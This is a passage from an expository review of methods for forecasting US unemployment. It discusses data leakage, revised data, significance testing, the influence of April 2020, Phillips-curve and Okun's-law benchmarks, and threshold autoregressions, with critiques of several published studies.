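Leakage can also happen while the researcher prepares the data. For example, filling in the missing unemployment rate for October 2025 with the average of September and November uses the November rate, which nobody had in October. Dividing jobless claims by their highest value in the whole sample makes the scaled figures for 2019 depend on claims in 2020. Such errors are often small. Gogas checked the effect on artificial data by computing fill-in values and outlier limits once on all the training rows, instead of separately for each fit. The validation scores changed by 0.03 or less.

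Choosing predictors on the full sample distorts the results much more. Another of Gogas's checks used data with 80 rows and 120 pure-noise predictors. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.50. When the software selected predictors once, using all the training rows, the cross-validated AUC was 0.77. When it repeated the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's fitting rows, the AUC was 0.42. With 80 rows, the strongest chance correlation between the target and any of 120 noise predictors will be about 0.3. If the software used the validation rows to choose that predictor, the chance correlation will appear in those rows too.

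A researcher might keep the ten FRED-MD series that best anticipated unemployment between 1960 and 2025, then test a model on the years since 2000. Data from the 2008 and 2020 recessions would then have influenced the choice of predictors, even if the researcher estimated every coefficient on earlier data. This mistake is easy to overlook. Gogas designed his software to prevent leakage, but an earlier version selected predictors once for all the validation folds until a referee objected. That selection never used the test data.

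A third problem is that a dataset puts all of January's figures on one row, but agencies publish them on different dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the unemployment rate for January 2026 on February 11. PBS's report on that release, *130,000 jobs added in January while labor revisions cut hundreds of thousands*, still had December's figure for job openings. A model that uses January's job openings to forecast February's unemployment therefore needs a number that forecasters didn't have on February 11. Other predictors contain part of what the model is supposed to forecast. Youth unemployment, for example, comes from the same survey as the overall rate and appears in the same release. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a medical study with a similar problem, which predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

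At long horizons, the outcomes in the training data can also come from after the forecast date. Suppose a researcher makes the first 12-month test forecast in March 2020 with a model fitted to every row through February 2020. The row for April 2019 pairs that month's predictors with the unemployment rate for April 2020, 14.8%, which was not yet known in March. Gogas deletes such rows from the end of the training period and leaves the same gap before each block of validation months, because the leak would otherwise also affect the choice of settings. The data used to train pretrained forecasting models may also include outcomes from the test period.

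### Revised data

Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a test on today's data uses numbers that past forecasters never saw. This hardly matters for the national unemployment rate, because the revisions are usually small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the rate once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustment, and the revision of January 2026 went back to January 2021. The Center for Retirement Research's *Unemployment Rate, 1929-2020* (2020), which used the first published figures, gives a rate of 13.3% for May 2020, and the current figure is 13.2%. When the Bureau adopted new population estimates in early 2026, its estimate of the labour force fell by 1.4 million people, but the unemployment rate did not change.

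Estimates of payroll employment, the count of jobs from a survey of employers, can change a lot after they are first published. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the release for January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Its estimate for January 2025 went from a gain of 111,000 jobs to a loss of 48,000. Semiotic's *The revision desk* shows that the estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000 when published in July 2025, a loss of 13,000 in September and a loss of 20,000 by the following March. The Bureau revises each month's figure twice as late replies come in, then corrects the series once a year against unemployment-insurance tax records. The annual correction lowered the job count for March 2025 by 898,000, but the preliminary correction for March 2026 is only 79,000, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions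 Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its job openings data each year, and the 2026 revision reached back five years, according to its *Revisions to the JOLTS estimates*. State unemployment rates can be revised more than the national rate. The State of Maine's *2026 Workforce Data Revisions* (2026) shows revisions of up to 0.3 percentage points in the state's monthly rate, which is large for a series that often moves by 0.1.

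Testing with revised data gives an unfair advantage to models with many predictors. The random walk and the autoregressive model use only the unemployment rate, so their scores would be nearly the same with the original data. A model that also uses payrolls gets better information in the test than it would have had in practice. Suppose it lowers its unemployment forecast by 0.05 points for every 100,000 new jobs. The revision to January 2025 job growth would then change the forecast by 0.08 points, almost as much as unemployment moves in a typical month. Researchers can avoid the problem by using FRED-MD's vintages.

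### Why leakage favours complex models

Leakage can help a complex model more than a simple one on the same dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan found evidence of this in research on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four of the 12 papers they identified that tested models on held-out data and shared all of their data and code. Those four were also the only ones that claimed complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.

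One of the four papers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used proxies for the outcome as predictors. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better in three papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had also raised logistic regression's scores, but the complex models fitted the false relations more easily. None of the errors could be detected just by reading the papers.

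Twelve papers in one field can't establish how often this happens elsewhere. But the mechanism should apply to unemployment, since a forest can use a leaked relation of any shape, while an AR can only use what its few coefficients allow. Civil wars, like recessions, are rare. One of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure.

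### False successes on simulated data

A researcher can report a false success without any leakage. Gogas measured how often this happens by simulating data from processes he knew. He generated 100 datasets for each of four designs, each dataset with 300 months of a target and five predictors. In two designs the target was a random walk and the predictors were useless, so no model could truly beat the no-change forecast. In the other two, one predictor accounted for 5% or 30% of the variance of next month's change. He trained ten models on the first 240 months of each dataset and forecast one month ahead over the last 60.

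The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each reporting rule declared a success. In the two random-walk columns every success is false.

| Reporting rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal (5%) | Strong signal (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of at least 0.5 on the test data | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten models on the test data beats the random walk | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
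| Model selected on training data beats the random walk, no significance test | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Benchmark first: the same, with a significant Diebold-Mariano test | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Hansen's test over all ten models | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Clark-West test of the selected model | 7 | 13 | 23 | 85 |
| White's Reality Check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high R-squared was not evidence of a signal, because it appeared about equally often with and without one. When the target was a random walk, the median R-squared of the selected model was 0.84.

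Reporting whichever of ten models did best on the test data produced a false success 32% of the time. Choosing the model on the training data helped only a little, because a useless model can still beat the random walk by luck over 60 months. It does so less than half the time because errors in its estimated coefficients make its forecasts less accurate. Gogas's benchmark-first rule adds a significance test, which reduced false successes to 0 to 1%. With only 100 datasets per design, finding zero false successes is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

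However, the benchmark-first rule misses most real improvements. It detected the weak signal in 5% of datasets and the strong one in 36%. Even a forecaster who knew the true equation would get an RMSE ratio of only about 0.975 from the weak signal, so a test with 60 forecasts would be expected to miss it. The strong signal would give a ratio of 0.84, a much larger gain than one would expect from a new unemployment model at a one-month horizon, and the rule still missed it in nearly two-thirds of datasets. When the software reports "no usable model", the test was often too short.

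Hansen's test did slightly better on both signals and still kept false successes at or below 5%. The Clark-West test was far more sensitive, but it gave too many false successes when the predictors were themselves random walks. This is a concern for unemployment models because many economic series behave like random walks. The Reality Check never detected a signal, even a strong one, probably because the ten models included some very bad ones.

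The simulation also exposed a bug in the software's version of Hansen's test, which returned a p-value near 0 instead of 1 when none of the ten models beat the benchmark. As a result, the test falsely reported success in 22% of the datasets in one random-walk design and 32% in the other. Gogas had already checked the test against other software, but only in cases where at least one model beat the benchmark.

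### US unemployment since 2010

Gogas then applied the same procedure to the US unemployment rate from January 1948 to September 2025. The models predicted the level of the rate from its latest 12 values, with no other predictors, so this tests only flexible functional forms. The software fitted the models once on data up to early 2010 and made forecasts from April 2010 onwards, including 185 at the one-month horizon.

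Gogas also ran two free forecasting libraries. StatsForecast includes AutoARIMA, which automatically chooses a linear model of the AR family. MLForecast includes gradient boosting, which adds up many small regression trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives his results as RMSE ratios against the random walk. The random walk's RMSE was 0.824 points at one month, 1.375 at three, 1.711 at six and 2.000 at twelve.

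| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model selected on training data | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gradient boosting in MLForecast, predicting levels | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gradient boosting in MLForecast, predicting changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

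At every horizon the selected model was linear, and its errors were 9 to 35% larger than the random walk's, though none of these differences was significant (p-values from 0.16 to 0.35). At 12 months the selected model's RMSE was 16% above the random walk's but 17% below AutoARIMA's, so a study that compared it only with AutoARIMA could have reported a success.

The tree methods did better than the random walk at horizons of three months or more, by as much as 19%. Anyone who compared all ten models on the test data would probably have reported this as a finding. Gogas treats it as a hypothesis to check on new data, because the software had not selected those models on the training data and Hansen's test gave a p-value of 0.12 at 12 months.

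The trees' advantage may reflect their inability to extrapolate rather than forecasting skill. Trees forecast from averages of past outcomes, and no month in the training data had a rate near 14.8%. After April 2020 the random walk projected that rate forward, while trees predicting levels had to forecast a lower one. Unemployment fell over the following year, so the lower forecasts were more accurate. MLForecast's results fit this explanation. Its gradient boosting lost the advantage when it predicted changes and added them to the latest rate, which allowed its forecasts to follow the rate to any level.

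The linear models had the opposite problem of overshooting. An autoregression in changes with a slope of 0.3 would have turned April's jump of 10.4 points into a forecast of 17.9% for May. The actual rate was 13.2%, so it would have missed by 4.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the random walk.

### The weight of April 2020

The random walk's one-month RMSE of 0.824 over 185 months gives a total squared error of 185 × 0.824² = 125.6. Its error in April 2020 was 14.8 − 4.4 = 10.4 points, or 108.2 when squared. That month therefore accounted for 86% of the total. Without it, the RMSE would have been 0.31.

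A model can forecast better than the random walk in nearly every month and still lose such a test. If a model misses April 2020 by 10.9 points and the random walk misses it by 10.4, the model's RMSE ratio to the random walk is 1.03, even if its errors are 10% smaller in the other 184 months. A model that misses April by only 9.9 points would have a ratio of 0.97, even with errors 10% larger in the other months.

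Significance tests don't solve this problem. If two models' squared errors differ by D in one month and are equal in all the others, the average difference over n months is D/n, and its standard error is also about D/n. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is therefore close to 1 whatever the size of D, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.32. Much the same happens at longer horizons when a few neighbouring months dominate and the test allows for their correlation. Gogas's test, which gave p-values of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.35 at 3, 6 and 12 months, had almost no chance of finding a significant difference.

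One response is to exclude the pandemic when scoring the forecasts. No economic data from before March 2020 could have predicted the shutdowns, and a model whose April forecast was slightly more accurate was probably lucky. But central banks care most about forecasts in bad times, and a researcher who decides what to exclude after seeing the results can determine which model scores best.

Long forecast horizons also make it harder to exclude the pandemic. Twelve-month forecasts made from April 2019 to March 2020 all have targets in the first year of the pandemic, and forecasts made over the next year start from an unusually high unemployment rate. Deleting a single month therefore removes very little of the pandemic's effect.

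Researchers who refit their models during a test also have to decide whether to include the pandemic months. Suppose an autoregression in monthly changes has a slope of 0.3 when fitted to 700 pre-pandemic changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Adding the changes up to May 2020 would cut the slope to about 0.01, and the model's forecasts from then on would be almost the same as a random walk's. This could not happen in Gogas's test because he fitted the models only once, on pre-pandemic data.

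Using absolute instead of squared errors keeps every month but reduces the influence of the largest miss. If the random walk's misses in the other 184 months averaged 0.15 points, April 2020 would account for 27% of its total absolute error. The model that was 10% better elsewhere and half a point worse in April would then beat the random walk, with an error ratio of 0.94.

Absolute error rewards forecasts of the median outcome, whereas squared error rewards forecasts of the mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that unemployment stays where it is over the next year and a 10% chance that it rises by two percentage points. The median forecast is no change, and the mean forecast is a rise of 0.2 points. Absolute error therefore favours the random walk, which forecasts no change, and gives a model no credit for recognising a modest risk of recession. It is probably best to choose the main error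 measure before the test and to report results with and without the pandemic, so that readers can see how much the pandemic affects them.

### A ranking without a benchmark

*Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine-Learning Regression Models* (Kim, 2025) has several of these problems at once. It compared seven methods of forecasting US unemployment, using 30 predictors and a later hold-out period. A random forest had the lowest mean squared error (0.0181), followed by support vector regression (0.0201) and two forms of gradient boosting, XGBoost (0.0210) and CatBoost (0.0342). The errors were larger for a linear regression fitted in small steps (0.0643), a recurrent neural network (0.1007) and ordinary linear regression (0.1262). The abstract singles out CatBoost as especially accurate, although it ranked fourth. The abstract also names job openings as one of the most influential predictors,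 but they are not among the 30 listed.

Kim mentions AR and ARIMA models when describing the method but reports no score for an AR model or for a random walk, which forecasts that the latest rate will repeat. The forest's typical error was √0.0181, or 0.13 percentage points. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.4% in December and 4.3% in January 2026. A random walk would have missed by 0.1 points in both December and January, for a mean squared error of 0.010, a little over half of the forest's. Kim tested the methods on other months, but the comparison suggests that all seven may have been less accurate than a random walk.

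The models also don't forecast in the usual sense, because Kim left out lags and matched each month's unemployment with predictors for the same month, including the youth unemployment rate. The row for March 2022 contains GDP growth of −1.0% for the first quarter of 2022, which could not yet have been published. Kim also filled missing values by copying the next available value backwards in time, which necessarily leaks later data into earlier rows.

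The weak result for linear regression is not good evidence of nonlinearity either. The data table has 48 rows, from January 2021 to December 2024. Five of the predictors, including hospital beds per person and women's retirement age, change only once a year, always in December. Over so few years, some of these series are exact combinations of the others, so least squares has no unique solution. This would explain why the regression's error varied between 0.13 and 0.29 when Kim changed only the units of the predictors, which should not affect a regression with a unique solution.

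Kim also tried six ways of scaling the data and ranked each method by its lowest error on the hold-out data. This amounts to using the hold-out data to choose among 42 combinations of method and scaling, which favours methods whose error varies a lot with scaling. The two methods that gained most were the linear regression fitted in small steps, whose error ranged from 0.06 to 5.09, and ordinary linear regression, whose error ranged from 0.13 to 3.47. The forest's error stayed between 0.018 and 0.020, so its lead over the linear methods did not come from this choice. At most, the ranking shows that tree methods and support vector regression were better than the other methods at reconstructing the unemployment rate from figures for the same month in one short period.

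## The Phillips curve as a forecast of unemployment

The Phillips curve is a natural third benchmark because, unlike the random walk and the autoregression, it uses economic theory. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that between 1861 and 1957 British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Later economists replaced wages with prices and used the relation mostly to forecast inflation. Reversing the relation to forecast unemployment is harder than it seems.

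### The equation and its inverse

The modern version of the curve includes expectations:

π = πᵉ − b(u − u*) + ε

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, u is the unemployment rate and ε is a shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The natural rate u*, also called the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations when there are no shocks. The San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* explains that inflation should rise when unemployment is below this rate and fall when it is above. The slope b measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap between u and u*. Many models use last year's inflation for πᵉ, so the equation describes changes in inflation.

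Solving for unemployment gives

u = u* − (π − πᵉ)/b + ε/b

A forecaster doesn't know ε and has to leave out the last term. Suppose the slope b is 0.2, expected inflation is 2.0%, and unemployment is at its natural rate of 4.5%. A shock of 0.3 points raises inflation to 2.3%. The forecaster then computes unemployment as 4.5 − 0.3/0.2 = 3.0%, an error of 1.5 points. The error is larger when the curve is flatter. If b were 0.1, the same shock would cause an error of 3 points.

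The slope has also changed over time. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) describes US data from 1960 to 1983 in which unemployment of 4% implied that inflation would rise by about one point over the following year. Between 1984 and 1999, the implied rise was only a quarter of a point. If the natural rate was 6% in both periods, the slopes were 0.5 and 0.125, so a one-point rise in inflation implies unemployment of 4% with the earlier slope and −2% with the later one.

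The equation also connects inflation and unemployment at the same date, so a forecast of next year's unemployment needs a forecast of next year's gap between actual and expected inflation. If the public's expectations are as good as the forecaster's, the best forecast of that gap is zero, and the unemployment forecast is the natural rate at every horizon. In November 2026, a forecaster who put the natural rate at 4.5% would have predicted a rise in unemployment from 4.0% to 4.5% in a single month.

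### Why a regression gives a different slope

One might hope to avoid the division by regressing u − u* on π − πᵉ. This does not recover −1/b. If the shocks are unrelated to unemployment, the regression slope is

−bσᵤ² / (b²σᵤ² + σ_ε²) = −R²/b

where σᵤ is the standard deviation of unemployment around its natural rate, σ_ε is that of the shocks, and R² is the share of the variance in π − πᵉ that unemployment accounts for. Take b = 0.2, σᵤ = 1.5 and σ_ε = 1. Then R² is 0.083 and the regression slope is −0.41, compared with −5 for the inverted curve.

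The regression predicts unemployment much better than the inverted curve because it accounts for most inflation surprises having nothing to do with unemployment. In this example, its typical error is 1.44 points, compared with 5.0 for the inverted curve and 1.50 for always forecasting the natural rate. If the shocks also affect unemployment, as a rise in oil prices can, neither calculation recovers the true slope, but the regression can still be useful for forecasting.

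The gap between the two slopes is even wider in US data. *The post-war U.S. Phillips curve* (King and Watson, 1994) fitted a vector autoregression (VAR) to monthly inflation and unemployment from 1954 to 1992. A VAR predicts each variable from its own past and the past of the others. The one-month surprises in the two series had a correlation of only −0.05. From the standard deviations that King and Watson report, regressing unemployment surprises on inflation surprises would give a slope of about −0.0035. King and Watson regressed inflation surprises on unemployment surprises and inverted the slope, which gave −1.56, with a standard error of 1.61.

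King and Watson assumed in turn that the immediate effect of inflation on unemployment was −1.56, −0.07 and zero. Depending on the assumption, a policy that permanently lowered inflation by one point would raise unemployment in the long run by about 0.7 points, by 0.3 points or hardly at all. The three versions are different interpretations of the same VAR, so they fit the data equally well and give the same forecasts. A forecaster can therefore use the VAR without deciding which is right.

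### Adding inflation to an autoregression

A fair test starts with an AR for unemployment and adds past inflation:

uₜ₊ₕ − uₜ = c + Σφᵢ Δuₜ₋ᵢ + Σγᵢ πₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ₊ₕ

Wage growth could replace π. If every γ is zero, the equation is a direct AR, so the question is whether adding inflation lowers the AR's out-of-sample error. The Clark-West test is suitable because the AR is nested in the larger model. The equation doesn't require estimating the natural rate or expected inflation, or dividing by a small slope.

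Economists have long disagreed about whether inflation drives unemployment or the reverse. According to *Does Banque de France control inflation and unemployment?* (2013), Irving Fisher argued in 1926 that inflation is the driver, and Phillips took the opposite view. King and Watson's results favour Phillips's view for forecasting. In their vector autoregression with 12 lags, past unemployment clearly helped predict inflation (F = 3.42, p below 0.005), but past inflation did not reliably help predict unemployment (F = 1.23, p = 0.26).

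These tests are in-sample, but they allow a rough estimate of out-of-sample performance. The F-statistic implies that 12 lags of inflation reduced the squared errors by about 3.2%. Twelve useless predictors would have reduced them by about 2.6% by chance, which leaves a real gain of roughly 0.6%. By the k/T rule, estimating 12 more coefficients from 468 months of data raises the out-of-sample squared errors by 2.6%. Adding inflation should therefore raise the one-month RMSE by about 1%. A model with only one or two lags of inflation would have less estimation error and might roughly match the AR.

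Inflation doesn't seem to help much more in forecasting unemployment at longer horizons. King and Watson calculated that inflation surprises unrelated to unemployment surprises in the same month accounted for about 1% of the error in forecasting unemployment one to four years ahead.

The relation between inflation and later unemployment also seems to have changed around 1970. King and Watson tested for a break at that date and found no significant change in an autoregression for unemployment (p = 0.23), but they found one after adding inflation to the equation (p = 0.02). They chose 1970 partly because earlier research had reported a shift then, which makes the test too likely to find a break. Tests that did not fix the date in advance gave a similar result.

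King and Watson also estimated a VAR on data from 1954 to 1969 and used it to forecast unemployment from 1970 to 1992. The table compares its RMSE, in percentage points, with that of a VAR estimated on data from the test period itself.

| Horizon | Estimated on 1954–69 | Estimated on 1970–92 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.208 | 0.174 | 1.20 |
| 6 months | 0.748 | 0.609 | 1.23 |
| 12 months | 1.344 | 1.104 | 1.22 |
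| 24 months | 1.851 | 1.680 | 1.10 |

Forecasts made with the older coefficients were 10 to 23% less accurate, which King and Watson regard as fairly stable performance given how much the economy had changed. But they compared the VARs only with each other, not with an AR or a random walk, so these figures can't show whether including inflation made the forecasts better or worse.

The VAR gave little warning of recessions. At the end of each of the seven recessions from 1958 to 1991, unemployment was higher than the VAR had forecast 24 months earlier, by 2.3 points on average. The misses were 3.4 points in March 1975 and 3.6 points in November 1982, even though King and Watson had estimated the coefficients on data that included both recessions. Measuring only at the ends of recessions guarantees some misses in this direction, since unemployment is high then, but a useful warning signal would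 have made them smaller.

King and Watson's data end in 1992, so their results can't show how well inflation would have predicted unemployment in 2008 or 2020. But the results do suggest that a Phillips-curve benchmark for unemployment is likely to be weaker than a plain autoregression, so beating only the Phillips curve is weak evidence that a machine-learning model forecasts well.

### How the natural rate can leak the future

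Some forecasters add the gap between unemployment and its natural rate to the equation because they expect the gap to close. They have to estimate the natural rate because nobody can observe it, and a 95% confidence interval for the estimate can easily be three percentage points wide. Analysts often smooth the unemployment series using data from before and after each date, which leaks later unemployment rates into the forecast.

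Using future data to estimate the natural rate can make a forecast look much more accurate than it is. Suppose unemployment is a random walk, so that no forecast can beat "no change", and an analyst estimates the natural rate for each month as the average unemployment rate from five years before to five years after. A regression of the next 12 months' change in unemployment on the gap between this average and the current rate would have an R-squared of 0.24, and its RMSE would be 0.87 times that of the random walk. This apparent gain of 13% comes entirely from the future half of the average and would disappear if the analyst averaged only past rates.

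Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found a similar problem with the output gap, the difference between actual and sustainable output. Gaps estimated with later data seemed quite useful for predicting inflation, but most of this usefulness disappeared when they used the estimates available at the time and tested the forecasts out of sample.

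An error in the natural rate, u*, affects unemployment forecasts more than inflation forecasts. If the Phillips curve has a slope of 0.2, a one-point error in u* changes the inflation forecast by 0.2 points but the unemployment rate implied by the inverted curve by a full point. To keep later data out of the forecast, the researcher has to re-estimate the natural rate at every forecast date. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, did this for their measures of economic slack. At each date, they extended the series with forecasts from an autoregression before smoothing it.

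### The curve's record in forecasting inflation

Economists have tested the Phillips curve much more thoroughly for forecasting inflation than for forecasting unemployment. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared three sets of Phillips-curve forecasts with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of the three sets was more accurate than the naive forecast over the previous 15 years. The Phillips-curve forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

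Stock and Watson report that Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 combinations of inflation measure, predictor and lags for 1984 to 1999. The resulting RMSEs ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast. According to Clement, the ratio was 1.01 for the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts from 1984 to 1996, which also drew on judgement.

The result also held in the euro zone. In *Evaluating Phillips Curve Based Inflation Forecasts in Europe*, Croonenbroeck and Stadtmann (2012) tested Phillips curves for 15 countries. The curves fit past data well, but a naive forecast predicted inflation better in almost every country.

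Stock and Watson review several replies showing that the result depended on the period and the benchmark. In 2002, Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that Phillips curves beat the naive forecast from 1977 to 1984 and, for one inflation measure, from 1993 to 2000. Forecasts based on a broad index of economic activity predicted the direction of inflation correctly 60 to 70% of the time. In earlier work by Stock and Watson, adding unemployment to an autoregression for inflation gave an RMSE ratio of 0.89 for 1970 to 1983 but 1.01 for 1984 to 1996.

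Clark and McCracken questioned in 2006 whether the Phillips curve had deteriorated. Using a bootstrap, they found that much of its poor forecasting performance from 1990 to 2003 could have arisen by chance even if the relation had remained stable. That period contains only 14 non-overlapping one-year forecasts.

Stock and Watson then compared 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation. Their benchmark treated inflation as a slowly moving trend plus noise and let the volatility of both change over time. Phillips curves did well in some episodes, especially the disinflation of the early 1980s, when unemployment was high. On average over the later years, there was little or no evidence that they beat the benchmark.

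More elaborate methods did little to change this. Stock and Watson discuss a study by Inoue and Kilian in which a single-factor regression forecast inflation from 1983 to 2003 with an RMSE 20% below that of an autoregression. Stock and Watson attribute the gain partly to a weak benchmark and partly to including 1983. Methods such as the lasso, applied to 30 predictors, had RMSEs between 0.97 and 1.14 times that of the single-factor regression. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) cites a 2007 comparison in which surveys of forecasters predicted inflation best, while Phillips curves did not reliably beat a small univariate model or a random walk.

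None of these studies tests whether inflation predicts unemployment, and predictive power in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. But the episodes in which the curve helped forecast inflation are not encouraging. Stock and Watson suspect that a forecaster who knew unemployment was about to jump by two points would lower the inflation forecast, regardless of the average test results. Someone forecasting unemployment has to predict that jump. By the time high unemployment has begun to pull inflation down, the jump is already in the data that an AR uses.

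### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The inverted curve can give impossible estimates of unemployment when inflation rises sharply, as it did in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that US consumer price inflation averaged 6.93% that year. Professional forecasters' estimates for the year, which they revised as the months passed, averaged 3.89%. If those estimates measure expected inflation, a slope of 0.2 implies that unemployment was (6.93 − 3.89)/0.2 = 15.2 percentage points below its natural rate, which would put it well below zero. The actual rate began the year above 6% and ended it near 4%.

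Using a different measure of expected inflation changes the unemployment forecast but doesn't make it reliable. Stevanović shows that Americans over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, expected higher inflation than those under 40, by one point in February 2021 and nearly two points by the middle of the year. With a slope of 0.2, using one group's expectations instead of the other's would change implied unemployment by five points in February and almost ten by midsummer. Even the older group's inflation forecast of about 6% would leave implied unemployment 4.7 points below the natural rate.

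The curve did better at forecasting inflation. Stevanović cites Reis (2026), in which a Phillips curve with household expectations predicted inflation well from 2021 to 2024. Reis updated the data every period, so those forecasts could respond once inflation had begun to rise. Stevanović set the harder task of forecasting all of 2021 with data that ended in December 2020. A standard time-series model predicted inflation of about 3.5%. Correcting it with the errors it had made in 1978 and 1979 raised the forecast to 6.83%, very close to the outcome. Stevanović argues that supply problems and rising commodity prices already suggested the 1970s as a parallel by December 2020, but the right parallel is much easier to choose after seeing what happened.

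Inverting a steeper Phillips curve would have given a less absurd unemployment forecast. With a slope of 1, the professional forecasts imply unemployment about three percentage points below its natural rate. But to use that slope, a forecaster would have had to know in early 2021 that the curve had steepened.

The fall in inflation was just as hard to reconcile with a simple inverse relation between inflation and unemployment. Twelve-month consumer price inflation dropped from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.4% in December 2023. Under King and Watson's intermediate assumption, lowering inflation by one point through weaker demand adds 0.66 point-years of unemployment in the first two years, where one point-year is one extra percentage point for a year. A fall of 5.7 points would then raise unemployment by an average of 1.9 points over two years. The unemployment rate was 3.6% in June 2022 and still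 below 4% at the end of 2023.

Supply shocks help explain the difference. Stevanović describes an emerging consensus that supply disruptions started the surge and strong demand sustained it. When such disruptions ease, inflation can fall without a rise in unemployment, so part of the fall came from ε rather than the unemployment gap. A forecaster who treated every movement in inflation as a signal about unemployment would have been wrong both when inflation rose and when it fell.

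### Okun's law as a rival benchmark

Okun's law connects unemployment to output instead of inflation. When output grows slowly, firms need fewer workers and unemployment tends to rise. A common form is

Δu = −c(g − g*)

where g is output growth and g* is the growth rate that keeps unemployment steady. With c = 0.5 and g* = 2%, a year in which output shrinks by 1% would raise unemployment by 1.5 points. An error of 0.3 points in forecasting growth changes the unemployment forecast by only 0.15 points. The same error in inflation moves the inverted Phillips curve by 1.5 points.

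Output growth is also hard to forecast, and output data arrive late. The first official estimate of US output for January to March comes out in late April, after the unemployment rates for all three months have been published. A fair benchmark therefore takes an autoregressive model of unemployment and adds only the output growth known at the forecast date, just as the fair Phillips-curve version adds past inflation. Monthly industrial production is available sooner than quarterly output, and data on worker flows into and out of unemployment measure changes in the labour market more directly.

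A benchmark with output data would also help explain why a machine-learning model does well. FRED-MD's main factor mostly tracks output and employment, so a model trained on that dataset already has the output information that Okun's law uses. If the model beats a plain AR but not an AR with output growth, its advantage probably came from the extra data rather than its flexible form.

In *Machine Learning-Based Forecasting of U.S. State Unemployment Rates for 2026*, Ma and Xie (2026) compared linear and flexible models that used output growth. They trained the models on quarterly state data from 2020 to 2024 and tested them on 2025. For Michigan and Hawaii, linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.051 for a random forest and 0.047 for gradient boosting, or typical misses of 0.10, 0.23 and 0.22 percentage points. Gradient boosting had fitted the training data almost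 perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting.

The test covered two states over four quarters, which gives at most eight observations, and Ma and Xie included no AR model or random walk for comparison. The linear model's accuracy also probably did not come from Okun's law. In a separate regression for the two states, each extra percentage point of quarterly growth was associated with unemployment 0.48 points lower, but growth and a fixed difference between the states explained only 20% of the variation in unemployment. Since unemployment in these states had standard deviations of 3.3 and 4.4 points, such a regression would have a mean squared error of around 10. The linear forecasting model's error on the training data was 0.006, so it must have had another input, most likely past unemployment, although Ma and Xie do not list one.

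## Early tests of nonlinear models and neural networks, 1997 to 2020

In the 1990s, economists tried to improve on linear forecasts of unemployment with small neural networks and with equations whose coefficients change over the business cycle, but neither was reliably better than a good linear model. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers connected with the Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and Dallas reported much larger gains, even over professional forecasters. Those gains are hard to trust because the models probably used better information than the forecasters had.

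### Threshold autoregressions

A threshold autoregression (TAR) can model unemployment as rising faster than it falls, which an ordinary autoregression cannot. It has two linear equations and switches between them when some variable crosses a threshold. Estima's course on these models calls a TAR "self-exciting" if that variable is the series itself.

Xiao, Chen and Guerard (2022), in *Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate*, estimated a TAR on monthly data from 1959 to 2019. With Δuₜ for the change in the rate in month t, their equations are

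Δuₜ = −0.07Δuₜ₋₁ + 0.20Δuₜ₋₂ + 0.12Δuₜ₋₃ + 0.20Δuₜ₋₄ + 0.13Δuₜ₋₅ + 0.04Δuₜ₋₆ + eₜ, if Δuₜ₋₃ ≤ 0.1

Δuₜ = 0.17Δuₜ₋₁ + 0.16Δuₜ₋₂ + 0.19Δuₜ₋₃ + 0.05Δuₜ₋₄ − 0.09Δuₜ₋₅ + 0.04Δuₜ₋₆ + eₜ, if Δuₜ₋₃ > 0.1

Suppose unemployment rose by 0.3 points last month and by 0.2 points two months before that, with no other changes. The lower equation applies and gives a further rise of 0.17 × 0.3 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.09 points. If the earlier rise had been 0.1 points instead of 0.2, the upper equation would apply and give −0.07 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.1 = −0.01 points. In a linear model with similar coefficients, the same difference would change the forecast by about 0.02 points.

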